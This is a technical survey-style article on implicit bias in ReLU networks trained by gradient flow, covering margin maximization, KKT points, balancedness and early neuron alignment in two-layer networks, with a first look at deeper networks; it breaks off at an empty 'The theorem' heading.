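# Implicit bias and alignment in deep ReLU networks: what carries over from two layers

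## Deep ReLU networks, gradient flow and the meanings of alignment

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach solutions of a particular kind when many solutions fit the training data equally well. A neural network usually has far more adjustable numbers, called weights, than training examples, so countless settings of the weights label every example correctly. Most of those settings do badly on new data. Gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest, still tends to reach settings that do well, even without a penalty on complexity. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys attempts to describe which solutions training reaches. These solutions depend on the architecture and on how one measures the error.

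Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give an example of the effect without neurons. For a system of linear equations $Ax=y$ with more unknowns than equations, gradient descent on the squared error, started at zero, ends at the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. If $x$ is instead written as the entrywise product of $L\ge 2$ vectors, and those vectors are trained on the same error with every entry starting at the same small value $\alpha$, training ends close to the nonnegative solution with the smallest sum of entries. That solution tends to be sparse (mostly zeros). As $\alpha$ decreases, the gap to the smallest possible sum shrinks like $1/\log(1/\alpha)$ for $L=2$ and like $\alpha^{L-2}$ for $L>2$.

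Practical networks are nonlinear, and their most common nonlinearity is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. Theorists have a fairly detailed account of how two-layer ReLU networks train from small initial weights. Individual neurons first turn towards a few directions while they are still tiny, and only then grow. Much later, once the network classifies all the training data correctly, the direction of the weights drifts towards a stationary point of a margin-maximization problem. It is much less clear how much of this holds for networks with three or more layers. Chou and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still trace the first theoretical insights to linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks.

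### The network, the losses and the flow

A bias-free ReLU network of depth $L$ computes

$$f(x;\theta)=W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)),$$

where $W_1,\dots,W_L$ are weight matrices, $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $\theta$ is the long vector that holds all the weights. Depth counts weight matrices, so a two-layer network has $L=2$ and one hidden layer. "Bias-free" means that no layer adds a constant to its input. That sense of "bias" has nothing to do with implicit bias. Row $i$ of $W_h$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$ in hidden layer $h$, and column $i$ of $W_{h+1}$ holds its outgoing weights.

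The training data are pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, $i=1,\dots,n$, and for classification $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The training loss $\mathcal L(\theta)$ is the sum of a penalty over the examples. Three penalties are common: the exponential loss $e^{-y_if(x_i;\theta)}$, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y_if(x_i;\theta)})$, and the square loss $\tfrac12(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i)^2$. The exponential and logistic losses are always positive and approach zero only as the outputs grow without limit. If training drives them to zero, the weights must grow to infinity, and only their direction can converge. The square loss can reach zero at finite weights.

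This difference hardly matters near the start of training from small weights, because all outputs are close to zero and the derivative of the loss at output zero governs the motion. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, note that the negative of this derivative is $y$ for the square loss and $y/2$ for the logistic loss. Both losses therefore move small weights in about the same direction, with the square loss moving them about twice as fast.

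Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights $\theta$ follow the differential equation $\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow because it is easier to analyze than discrete steps.

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its gradient does not exist. The standard replacement for the gradient is the Clarke subdifferential, written $\partial$. At a given point, it is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching that point. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval $[0,1]$. Gradient flow then becomes a differential inclusion, $\frac{d\theta}{dt}\in-\partial\mathcal L(\theta)$ for almost every time $t$.

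The inclusion always has a solution, but it may have several from the same starting point. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) point this out in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* and prove their results for every solution. Many theorems on deep networks rule this out by assuming a locally Lipschitz gradient, one that changes at a bounded rate near every point. Squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, has such a gradient, since its slope $2\max(0,z)$ rises continuously from zero. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so theorems that need this assumption do not apply to ReLU networks.

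A milder condition is definability, which requires the network and the loss to belong to a class of functions (an o-minimal structure) that excludes endless oscillation. ReLU layers, the exponential and the logistic loss all satisfy it. Without definability, the weight direction can circle forever under gradient flow, as it does for a smooth function constructed in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019).

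### Homogeneity

For $c\ge0$, $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$, so a positive factor passes straight through a ReLU. Multiply every weight matrix by $c$ and each layer contributes one factor:

$$f(x;c\theta)=cW_L\,\sigma(cW_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(cW_1x)\cdots))=c^Lf(x;\theta).$$

This property is called homogeneity of order $L$. The calculation would fail if later layers added constants or if the network had skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged.

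Differentiate $f(x;c\theta)=c^Lf(x;\theta)$ with respect to $c$ and set $c=1$. The result is Euler's identity,

$$\langle\theta,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\rangle=L\,f(x;\theta).$$

At a kink it holds for every element of the Clarke subdifferential, so ReLU networks keep it in full.

The identity controls the size of the weights late in training. Let $q_i=y_if(x_i;\theta)$, which is positive exactly when the network labels example $i$ correctly. For the exponential loss, Lyu and Li derive $\frac12\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta\|^2=L\sum_ie^{-q_i}q_i$, so the norm grows once every $q_i$ is positive.

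Homogeneity explains why depth slows early training. The gradient of $f$ is homogeneous of order $L-1$, so, as *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes, the origin is a critical point of the loss for every $L \ge 2$. Weights of size $\delta$ move at a speed of about $\delta^{L-1}$, which is $\delta^{L-2}$ relative to their own size. This relative speed does not depend on $\delta$ when $L=2$, but it is proportional to $\delta$ when $L=3$, so halving the starting weights then roughly doubles the time they take to turn.

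### The margin and its stationary points

The margin of a network on its training set is the smallest of the numbers $q_i$. Doubling all the weights multiplies it by $2^L$ without changing a single classification, so it makes sense to divide the scale out. The normalized margin is

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i y_if(x_i;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Maximizing it over all directions is equivalent to solving the max-margin problem,

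$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Along any direction with a positive margin, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints make the tightest one hold with equality. The objective is then $\frac12\bar\gamma^{-2/L}$, which is smallest where the normalized margin is largest.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the first-order conditions for such a problem. A feasible $\theta$ is a KKT point if there are numbers $\lambda_i\ge0$ and subgradients $g_i\in\partial_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$ with

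$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_iy_ig_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_i\,(y_if(x_i;\theta)-1)=0\ \text{ for all } i.$$

In words, the weight vector is a nonnegative combination of the label-signed gradients on the examples with margin exactly 1. Lyu and Li prove that every optimum of the max-margin problem satisfies these conditions. A point that satisfies them need not be optimal, however, because the constraints are not convex in the weights. Vardi compares this to finding a point of zero gradient, which may or may not be a minimum.

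*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a two-variable example in which a KKT point of the margin problem is not even a local optimum. It uses a two-layer network with diagonal weights and a single example, $x=(1,2)$ with label $+1$. When both layers have the same weights $(a,b)$, the output is $a^2+2b^2$ and half the squared weight norm is $a^2+b^2$. The problem is then to find the point closest to the origin in the region $a^2+2b^2\ge1$, which lies on and outside an ellipse. The solution is the near end of the ellipse, $(0,1/\sqrt2)$. But the KKT conditions only require that the line from the origin meet the ellipse at a right angle, which also happens at the far end, $(1,0)$. Moving slightly along the ellipse from there, to $(\sqrt{1-\epsilon},\sqrt{\epsilon/2})$, lowers $a^2+b^2$ from $1$ to $1-\epsilon/2$, so $(1,0)$ is not a local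 optimum.

Gradient flow can end in the bad direction. Under the exponential loss the weights obey $\dot a=e^{-q}a$ and $\dot b=2e^{-q}b$ with $q=a^2+2b^2$, so a flow that starts with $b=0$ keeps $b=0$ and diverges along the bad axis. The same equations imply, though the theorem does not state it, that any start with $b\neq0$ ends in the good direction, because $b/a$ grows without bound. But random initialization does not avoid bad KKT points in general. Vardi and colleagues also give a fully connected two-layer ReLU network in which random starting weights lead to one with positive probability.

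### Four things that go by the name of alignment

Training from small weights passes through several phases. At first the loss barely moves. Then the weights move away from the origin and the loss drops, often in steps, until the network fits the data. The late phase begins once the network classifies every training example correctly, and it continues forever because the exponential and logistic losses never reach zero. Authors use "alignment" and "convergence in direction" for different events in different phases, so a theorem about one event can easily be miscited as covering another.

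Neuron alignment happens in the early phase of training. Boursier and Flammarion study it for two-layer ReLU and leaky ReLU networks. They claim that the direction $w_j/\|w_j\|$ of a neuron's incoming weight vector $w_j$ turns towards one of a few directions fixed by the data while $\|w_j\|$ stays small. In a toy run in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), fifty neurons in the plane start out pointing in scattered directions. By the end of the alignment phase, each has either gone dead or joined one of two groups, and the neurons within each group point along nearly the same line. The weights in the two groups grow only after that, and the loss falls in two sharp drops.

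Directional convergence means that the normalized weight vector of the whole network, $\theta/\|\theta\|$, has a limit, regardless of how the norm behaves. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove it for the late phase of training under assumptions that allow deep ReLU networks. Kumar and Haupt use "early directional convergence" to mean that the whole weight vector of a deep network approaches a direction while its norm is still very small. ReLU satisfies the hypotheses of the late result but not those of the early one.

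Gradient alignment is also a late-phase property. The angle between $\theta$ and the negative loss gradient $-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$ goes to zero, so in the limit the weights move in the direction they already point. This does not follow from directional convergence alone, because the weights are the accumulated sum of past gradients, and a limit for the direction of the sum constrains the gradients only on average. Ji and Telgarsky prove gradient alignment under the extra assumption of locally Lipschitz gradients, which excludes ReLU.

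Layer alignment is a relation between neighbouring weight matrices. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, consider networks without activation functions, trained on linearly separable data. As training continues, each matrix divided by its norm approaches a rank-one matrix $u_kv_k^\top$, and $|\langle v_{k+1},u_k\rangle|\to1$. In the limit, layer $k$ produces output only in the direction to which layer $k+1$ responds, so no weight is used to produce signals that a later layer would discard.

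This list of meanings is not complete. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) uses "alignment" for an early event in linear networks, in which the singular spaces of the weights start to line up with those of a fixed matrix while the singular values and the loss stay at their initial scale. It happens early, like neuron alignment, but involves singular spaces, like layer alignment.

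### Balancedness

Layer alignment in linear networks rests largely on a conservation law. Under gradient flow, the matrix

$$W_hW_h^\top-W_{h+1}^\top W_{h+1}$$

does not change over time, for any two adjacent layers with no activation function between them. For ReLU networks Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove a weaker law, at any depth and for any differentiable loss. For each hidden neuron, the squared norm of its incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing weights stays constant.

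The proof is a short application of the chain rule. Take one training example and one neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $u$. Let $p$ be the vector of signals entering the neuron's layer, $z=\langle w,p\rangle$ the neuron's input, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the next layer. The outgoing weights affect the loss only through $\sigma(z)u$, so their gradient is $\sigma(z)g$. The incoming weights affect it only through $z$, so theirs is $\langle u,g\rangle\sigma'(z)p$. Gradient flow then gives

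$$\frac{d}{dt}\|u\|^2=-2\,\sigma(z)\langle u,g\rangle,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2=-2\,\langle u,g\rangle\,\sigma'(z)\,z.$$

ReLU satisfies $\sigma'(z)z=\sigma(z)$. At the kink $z=0$, both sides are zero for any choice of $\sigma'(0)\in[0,1]$. The two rates are therefore equal, and summing over the examples finishes the proof.

These per-neuron quantities are the diagonal entries of the conserved matrix in the linear case. The off-diagonal entries compare two different neurons. With ReLU, conservation fails for these entries when an example activates only one of the two neurons, because the rates no longer match. This is an inference from the same chain rule, not a result of Du and colleagues.

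Losing the off-diagonal entries matters because the full conserved matrices help control the rank of the weights. Suppose a linear network with a single output starts exactly balanced, so that all the conserved matrices are zero. The last matrix $W_L$ is a row, so $W_L^\top W_L$ has rank one. Then $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$ also has rank one, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer. From other starting points the mismatch stays bounded, so it becomes negligible relative to the weights if their norms go to infinity. If the weights stay finite, it need not become negligible, and *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the bias towards low rank is limited to nearly balanced starts. For ReLU, the diagonal law relates the sizes of the layers but gives no such control over their rank.

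The control over size is visible in practice, even with finite steps. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 data points with the square loss, starting each layer at a squared norm of about 0.1. After 10,000 steps of gradient descent the three squared norms were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. (They also report that the differences never exceeded 0.14, so the first figure is probably a misprint for 43.90.)

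### Two questions about deep ReLU networks

The neurons of a two-layer network settle in direction early in training, while their weights are small. Kumar and Haupt prove early directional convergence for homogeneous networks of every order above two, but only with locally Lipschitz gradients. They note that this condition excludes deep ReLU networks, so their result doesn't establish whether the small weights of those networks do the same.

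Lyu and Li show that, for ReLU networks of any depth, once the loss is small enough, every limiting direction of the weights is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem. This does not guarantee that the trained network maximizes the margin, because a KKT point can be far from optimal. On the ellipse, one of the KKT points is the worst point on the curve.

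## How neurons align early in two-layer ReLU networks

A two-layer network is a sum over its $m$ hidden neurons,

$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),$$

where $w_j$ holds the input weights of neuron $j$ and the number $a_j$ is its only output weight. Let $r_i$ be the residual on example $i$, meaning minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output $f(x_i;\theta)$. For the square loss this is $y_i-f(x_i;\theta)$. Under gradient flow each neuron obeys

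$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_jD(w_j),\qquad \frac{da_j}{dt}=\langle w_j,D(w_j)\rangle,\qquad D(w)=\sum_{i:\,\langle w,x_i\rangle>0}r_ix_i.$$

Only the examples that activate the neuron enter the sum. If $\langle w,x_i\rangle$ is zero, the Clarke subdifferential allows any factor between 0 and 1 on that example's term.

Neurons influence one another only through the residuals. Each neuron's contribution to the output is a product of two weights that are small early in training, so weights of size $10^{-4}$ give contributions of size $10^{-8}$. The residuals therefore stay close to their values at zero output, which are the labels $y_i$, or half the labels for the logistic loss. If we replace $r_i$ with $y_i$, the vector $D(w)$ depends only on $w$ and the data, so each neuron evolves independently of the others.

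Balancedness removes another variable. The quantity $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ stays constant, so a neuron that starts with $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$ keeps that equality, and its output weight never changes sign. Call this sign $s$, and write $w=\rho u$ with $\rho$ the norm and $u$ a unit vector. Substituting $a=s\rho$ gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=s\,\bigl(D(u)-\langle D(u),u\rangle u\bigr),\qquad \frac{d\log\rho}{dt}=s\,\langle D(u),u\rangle.$$

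The norm has dropped out of the first equation, so a neuron of size $10^{-8}$ turns exactly as fast as one of size $10^{-4}$.

The inner product in both equations is a function on the unit sphere,

$$G(u)=\langle D(u),u\rangle=\sum_i y_i\,\sigma(\langle u,x_i\rangle).$$

$G(u)$ is large when a neuron with direction $u$ responds strongly to positive examples and weakly to negative ones. The neuron's direction follows gradient ascent on $G$ if its output weight is positive and gradient descent if it is negative. The neuron grows at rate $sG(u)$, so it grows faster as its direction improves.

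### One neuron and one example

Take a single example, a unit vector $x$ with label $+1$, and a balanced neuron with a positive output weight. Let $\phi$ be the angle between $w$ and $x$. As long as $\phi<90°$ the neuron is active, $D(u)=x$, and the equations become

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=-\sin\phi,\qquad \frac{d\log\rho}{dt}=\cos\phi.$$

The first equation has the solution $\tan(\phi/2)=e^{-t}\tan(\phi_0/2)$. A neuron that starts at 60 degrees comes within 5 degrees of $x$ at time $\ln(\tan 30°/\tan 2.5°)\approx2.58$.

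Gradient flow changes $w$ only along $x$, so the part of $w$ perpendicular to $x$ stays fixed and $\rho\sin\phi$ is constant. As the angle $\phi$ falls from 60 to 5 degrees, its sine falls from 0.866 to 0.087, so the norm $\rho$ grows by a factor of about 9.9. A neuron with initial norm 0.0001 therefore has a norm of only about 0.001 when it is nearly aligned. The network's output is then about one millionth, so using the label in place of the residual introduces little error.

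Growth takes longer than alignment. The norm needs about 4.6 more units of time to reach 0.1, by which point the angle is 0.05 degrees. With an initial norm of $10^{-8}$, alignment to 5 degrees still takes 2.58 units, but growing from there to 0.1 takes about 13.8. Reducing the initial norm lengthens growth logarithmically but doesn't change the alignment time, which is why alignment finishes before the loss changes noticeably.

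A neuron that starts more than 90 degrees from $x$ is called dead because it does not respond to $x$ and never moves. A neuron that starts at 60 degrees with a negative output weight turns away from $x$, reaches 90 degrees at time 0.55, and stops there, having lost 13% of its norm.

The timing depends on both layers being small. If the output weight is fixed at $\pm1$, $w$ moves at a speed that does not shrink with its norm, so the turning time becomes proportional to that norm. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a result of this kind for equations that track only the two input-weight vectors. From suitable starts, both neurons come within any chosen tolerance of the target direction after a time proportional to the initial norm. But the norms start growing at full speed immediately. This is probably why Min, Mallada and Vidal, in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU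 Networks with Small Initialization*, saw no separate alignment phase on images of handwritten digits when they trained only the first layer.

### Finitely many directions

With several examples, the hyperplanes $\langle w,x_i\rangle=0$ divide the space of input weights into cones. The weight vectors in a cone all activate the same examples, so $D$ is constant there and $G$ is linear. A nonzero $D$ is called an extremal vector if $D$ or $-D$ lies in the cone where it is computed. A neuron's direction can stop changing when it is parallel to an extremal vector in that cone.

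Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) first described this early alignment in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They began by training a network of 200 hidden neurons on five points with inputs $-2,-1,0,1,2$ and target values $1,0,1,0,1$. Large initial weights gave an arbitrary-looking curve through the points, while small ones usually gave linear interpolation. During training, the neurons' kinks moved and lined up with one another before the loss changed much. They report the same behavior in deep networks but analyze only networks with one hidden layer.

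Their argument for alignment uses the rate at which a neuron climbs. Along the direction equation,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,sG(u)=\|D(u)\|^2\sin^2\angle(u,D(u)),$$

where $\angle(u,D(u))$ is the angle between the two vectors. The value $sG(u)$ therefore rises at a definite minimum speed whenever the neuron is active and not yet lined up with $\pm D(u)$. Since $G$ is bounded on the sphere, this cannot continue for long. Every neuron, apart from a set of starting points of probability zero, ends up either dead or near an extremal vector.

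They conclude from this that, as the scale of the initial weights goes to zero, the trained function converges to one of finitely many functions that depend on the data but not on the network's width. For $K$ training points on a line, these functions are piecewise linear with at most $2K+1$ kinks. The theorem assumes inputs in general position, gradient flow, and a loss whose derivative changes at a bounded rate.

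The alignment part of the proof is more careful than the rest. Maennel and colleagues describe the final steps, which carry the result through the rest of training, as a "physicist's proof". They also assume that a standard theorem on differential equations extends to equations with kinks. Min and colleagues object that the 2018 paper doesn't show that the approximation is accurate at a finite initial scale, or that alignment finishes before the approximation breaks down. They also write that the paper gives no upper bound on the alignment time, which is a little unfair because the appendix does give one, though only for the idealized system in which the residuals never change.

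### A time bound for well-separated data

Min and colleagues supply the missing estimates for data in which any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels a negative one. They measure the separation by the smallest normalized value,

$$\mu=\min_{i,j}\frac{\langle y_ix_i,\,y_jx_j\rangle}{\|x_i\|\|x_j\|}>0.$$

The theorem assumes ordinary ReLUs, an exponential or logistic loss, and balanced initialization of every neuron. It also assumes that no neuron starts exactly along the summed inputs of the class opposite to its output sign, which holds with probability one for random weights. Where gradient flow has several solutions, the theorem covers those in which dead neurons stay dead.

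Under these assumptions, after a time $t_1$ of order $\log n/\sqrt\mu$, every neuron with a positive output weight is either dead or activated by all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The same holds for neurons with negative output weights, with the classes exchanged. If each class has at least one live neuron, the loss then falls at a rate of order $1/t$, the first layer's norm goes to infinity, and its stable rank (squared Frobenius norm over squared spectral norm) is at most 2 in the limit.

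The time bound comes from counting activation changes. On such data $D$ has a positive inner product with every $y_ix_i$. When a positive neuron is on the boundary of responding to example $i$, the flow therefore pushes it towards responding if the example is positive and away from responding if it is negative. The neuron can only gain positive examples and lose negative ones, so it makes at most $n$ changes. The time between changes is at most of order $1/(n_a\sqrt\mu)$, where $n_a$ is the number of currently active examples. Summing the $1/n_a$ terms gives the logarithm.

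After alignment, each group of live neurons responds to every example of its own class and none of the other, so on the training data the network behaves like two separate linear networks, one per class. This explains both the convergence rate and the 2 in the rank bound.

The price is the initial scale. The true direction velocity differs from the idealized one by an amount of order $\epsilon n\sqrt h$, where $\epsilon$ is the scale and $h$ the number of neurons, but only up to a time of order $\frac1n\log\frac{1}{\sqrt h\,\epsilon}$. Alignment has to finish before then, which requires

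$$\epsilon=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{\sqrt\mu}\log n\right)\right).$$

For 100 examples with $\mu=0.25$, and ignoring the hidden constants, the exponential is about $e^{-921}$, too small for standard double-precision arithmetic. Their experiments used much larger initial weights. They centred the images of the digits 0 and 1, which makes the separation condition hold approximately, and gave 50 neurons unbalanced random weights with standard deviation $10^{-6}$. The neurons aligned with the summed inputs of their classes after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The alignment then dropped somewhat, which Min and colleagues attribute to the separation condition holding only approximately.

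Neurons align more slowly when the examples are poorly separated. Min and colleagues trained on two positive examples in the plane, $(1,0)$ and $(\sin\delta,\cos\delta)$. With $\delta=0.1$ every live neuron came to respond to both examples. With $\delta=0.001$ some had not done so by step 7,000, and one still had not by step 21,000. The one-example equation shows why. A balanced positive neuron that responds only to the first example turns towards it, and must come within angle $\delta$ of it before responding to the second. From 30 degrees away this takes 1.7 units of time for $\delta=0.1$ and 6.3 for $\delta=0.001$. So in this example the time grows only like $\log(1/\mu)$, much more slowly than the general bound of order $1/\sqrt\mu$. When the inputs are exactly orthogonal, the neuron never responds to the second example. In the corresponding experiment some neurons ended up aligned with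 one input alone, and only those aligned with the sum of the two grew.

### General data

Boursier and Flammarion drop the separation condition. Their theorem covers regression and classification with ReLU or leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs. It allows any loss whose derivative with respect to the output changes at a bounded rate and is nonzero at output zero unless the label is zero. Neuron $j$ starts at $\lambda/\sqrt m$ times a random draw that satisfies $|a_j|\ge\|w_j\|$. This condition is weaker than exact balance but still fixes the sign of $a_j$ throughout training. The data must come from a distribution with a density, which rules out coincidences such as a cone's $D$ lying exactly on the boundary of that cone. The most restrictive assumption is that $G$ has no saddle points.

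Fix any $\varepsilon$ below $1/3$ and let $D_{\max}$ be the largest length of $D(w)$ at output zero. If $\lambda$ is below a threshold, then up to the time

$$\tau=\frac{\varepsilon\ln(1/\lambda)}{D_{\max}}$$

no output weight grows or shrinks by more than a factor $\lambda^{-2\varepsilon}$. At time $\tau$, each neuron covered by the theorem is either dead or aligned with an extremal vector $D$, with an error of order $\lambda^{\varepsilon\|D\|/D_{\max}}$. (There is also a borderline case in which it points exactly opposite to its own $D$.) Neurons with positive output weights align with local maxima of $G$, and those with negative ones with local minima. The theorem leaves out neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they should turn to, since these can take arbitrarily long to get going.

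For example, with $\lambda=10^{-8}$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, and ignoring constants, weights can grow by a factor of at most $10^4$ by time $\tau$, and the output, of order $\lambda^{2-4\varepsilon}$, stays around $10^{-8}$. The alignment error is about 0.01 for the longest extremal vector but about 0.3 for one a quarter as long, so neurons moving toward weak directions may still be far from them when the guarantee ends.

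The threshold on $\lambda$ depends on the data but not on the number of neurons, so the theorem holds even as the width goes to infinity. How the threshold depends on the number of examples or the input dimension is unclear in general. $G$ has no saddle points when the inputs are two-dimensional, and Boursier and Flammarion report that the same is true in all earlier papers that track the full course of training. They also prove a version that allows saddles but requires a stronger condition on the neurons, because a neuron passing near a saddle can become arbitrarily slow.

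The number of extremal vectors determines how simple the network is after alignment. There are at most about $n^d$ possible cones for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, but most contain no extremal vector. The earlier full analyses found one or two extremal vectors, except for one that found four on data labelled by an exclusive-or rule.

More recent papers find the same order of events with discrete steps. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies gradient descent on both layers when the target is a linear function with coefficient vector $a$. From small random weights, one neuron aligns with $a$ and the other with $-a$ to within a fixed angle, in a number of steps of order $1/(\eta\|a\|)$ for step size $\eta$. This number does not depend on the initial scale, which agrees with the one-example calculation. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*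 (2026) reports a run with 1,000 neurons trained on one randomly drawn example at a time. Each neuron first turned towards one of two opposite directions, depending on the sign of its output weight, while the loss hardly changed. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) is among the papers that follow two-layer networks from alignment until they fit the data.

### When alignment prevents fitting

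Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that alignment can reduce a network to the equivalent of one neuron, which in general cannot fit the data. If all labels are positive and all inputs lie inside the unit ball (with an extra coordinate fixed at 1 to act as a bias), $G$ has only one extremal vector, and a network with infinitesimal initial weights collapses in this way. They regarded this as an artefact of the infinitesimal limit and expected that realistic small weights would leave some neurons in every cone. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the collapse also happens at a finite initialization scale, for any width.

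Their example has three points, and its geometry is easiest to see in the limiting case, with inputs at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ on a line and labels 1, 0 and 1. The theorem covers a small region of datasets close to this one, so the failure does not depend on exact values. Two neurons fit the limiting case perfectly, since $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=|x|$. But in the theorem's datasets, all the labels are positive and the three inputs, with the extra coordinate included, have positive inner products with one another. There is a single extremal vector, $\frac13\sum_iy_ix_i$, and every positive neuron that responds to any example turns towards it. The positive neurons then grow together as if they were one neuron, active on all three points. Such a neuron is linear on the data, so its best fit is the least-squares line, which in the limiting case is flat at height $2/3$.

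The residuals at the line are $\frac13,-\frac23,\frac13$. The network could lower its loss with a positive neuron that responds only to the right-hand point, but none is left. The live positive neurons have all turned to the common direction, and the dead ones never move. Negative neurons remain, and one might expect them to pull the middle point down. They cannot, because every direction that responds to the middle point also responds to an outer one. The least-squares condition $\sum_ir_ix_i=0$ fixes the balance. For a direction $u$ that responds to the middle and right points but not the left,

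$$r_2\langle u,x_2\rangle+r_3\langle u,x_3\rangle=-r_1\langle u,x_1\rangle>0,$$

so a neuron there with a negative output weight would raise the loss. Training ends at a spurious stationary point, one with positive loss although the network could represent a function with zero loss.

Boursier and Flammarion checked this with 200,000 neurons, $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and two million steps of gradient descent, on inputs $-0.75$, $-0.5$ and $0.125$ with labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The network converged to the least-squares line, which has a value of about 0.67 at $-0.5$, where the label is 0.1.

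Earlier theorems guarantee that infinitely wide two-layer networks reach a global minimum. They rely on neurons continuing to point in every direction throughout training, which holds if the activation is differentiable or the dataset is infinite. With ReLU and finitely many examples, alignment can leave whole regions of directions without any neurons in a finite time. If some neurons start unbalanced, with $|a_j|<\|w_j\|$, their output weights can change sign early in training, and in the three-point example the network then reaches a global minimum. An unbalanced start does not always prevent failure, though. On 40 points labelled by a network of 8 neurons, it led to a function equivalent to only 5 neurons, and training stopped there. With leaky ReLU, the three-point failure disappears unless the initial scale shrinks as the width grows.

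### What the proofs use

Chou and colleagues restate the argument for two layers and write that extensions to more layers "seem to be widely open". The proofs rely on the following properties of two-layer networks, several of which fail with a second hidden layer.

1. The output is quadratic in the weights. Each neuron's equations are then linear in its own weights as long as its activation pattern lasts, so the turning time does not depend on the initial scale, while the time to grow to normal size increases like $\log(1/\lambda)$.

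2. Neurons interact only through the network's output. While the output is negligible, the equations separate into one small system per neuron.

3. The hidden neurons receive the training inputs themselves, which never change. The cones are therefore fixed, and so is $G$ once the labels replace the residuals.

4. Each hidden neuron has one output weight, a single number. Balancedness ties its size to the norm of the input weights and fixes its sign, so a neuron climbs $G$ throughout the phase or descends it throughout.

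5. $G$ is linear on each of finitely many cones and has at most one critical point in each, which leaves finitely many directions for the neurons to settle in.

6. The resting directions survive small errors. For data in general position, a neuron that has reached the cone of its extremal vector stays there even though the true residuals differ slightly from the labels. Boursier and Flammarion need this at the kinks in particular, where a neuron may rest exactly on the boundary between two cones and the flow from both sides must keep pushing it back.

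## Early directional convergence in deeper networks with smooth activations

In a two-layer network, each neuron climbs or descends the function $G$ independently. With a third layer, the neurons are no longer independent, because the signals entering a neuron depend on other weights that are also changing. Kumar and Haupt therefore track the vector of all the weights rather than individual neurons.

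### The neural correlation function

Take a fixed vector $z$ with one entry per training example. The neural correlation function (NCF) is

$$N_z(\theta)=\sum_i z_i\,f(x_i;\theta).$$

Early in training the relevant $z$ is the vector of residuals at output zero. For the square and logistic losses this is the label vector $y$ up to a constant factor, so take $z=y$ and write $N$. Near the origin the outputs are negligible and

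$$-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i\bigl(y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\bigr)\nabla f(x_i;\theta)\approx\nabla N(\theta),$$

so gradient descent on the loss is almost gradient ascent on the NCF. For a two-layer ReLU network the NCF is $\sum_j a_j\|w_j\|\,G(w_j/\|w_j\|)$, which is why each neuron had its own small problem there.

The NCF is homogeneous of order $L$, so its values on the unit sphere determine it everywhere. The constrained NCF is the problem of maximizing $N(v)$ subject to $\|v\|=1$. A unit vector $v_*$ is a KKT point of this problem if

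$$\nabla N(v_*)=\lambda v_*,\qquad\text{where }\lambda=L\,N(v_*)\text{ by Euler's identity.}$$

The gradient at such a point is parallel to the point itself. If $N(v_*)>0$, gradient ascent from $v_*$ moves straight outward and never turns.

The following example, which is not from the paper, shows what these points look like. Let $f(x;\theta)=\frac13(\theta_1^3x_1+\theta_2^3x_2)$, which has order 3, and let the training inputs be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label 1. Then $N(\theta)=\frac13(\theta_1^3+\theta_2^3)$ and $\nabla N=(\theta_1^2,\theta_2^2)$. The KKT points with positive value are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The first two are maxima with value $0.333$. The third has value $0.236$ and is the lowest point on the arc between them, so a KKT point of the NCF need not be a maximum, as with the margin problem.

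### The theorem

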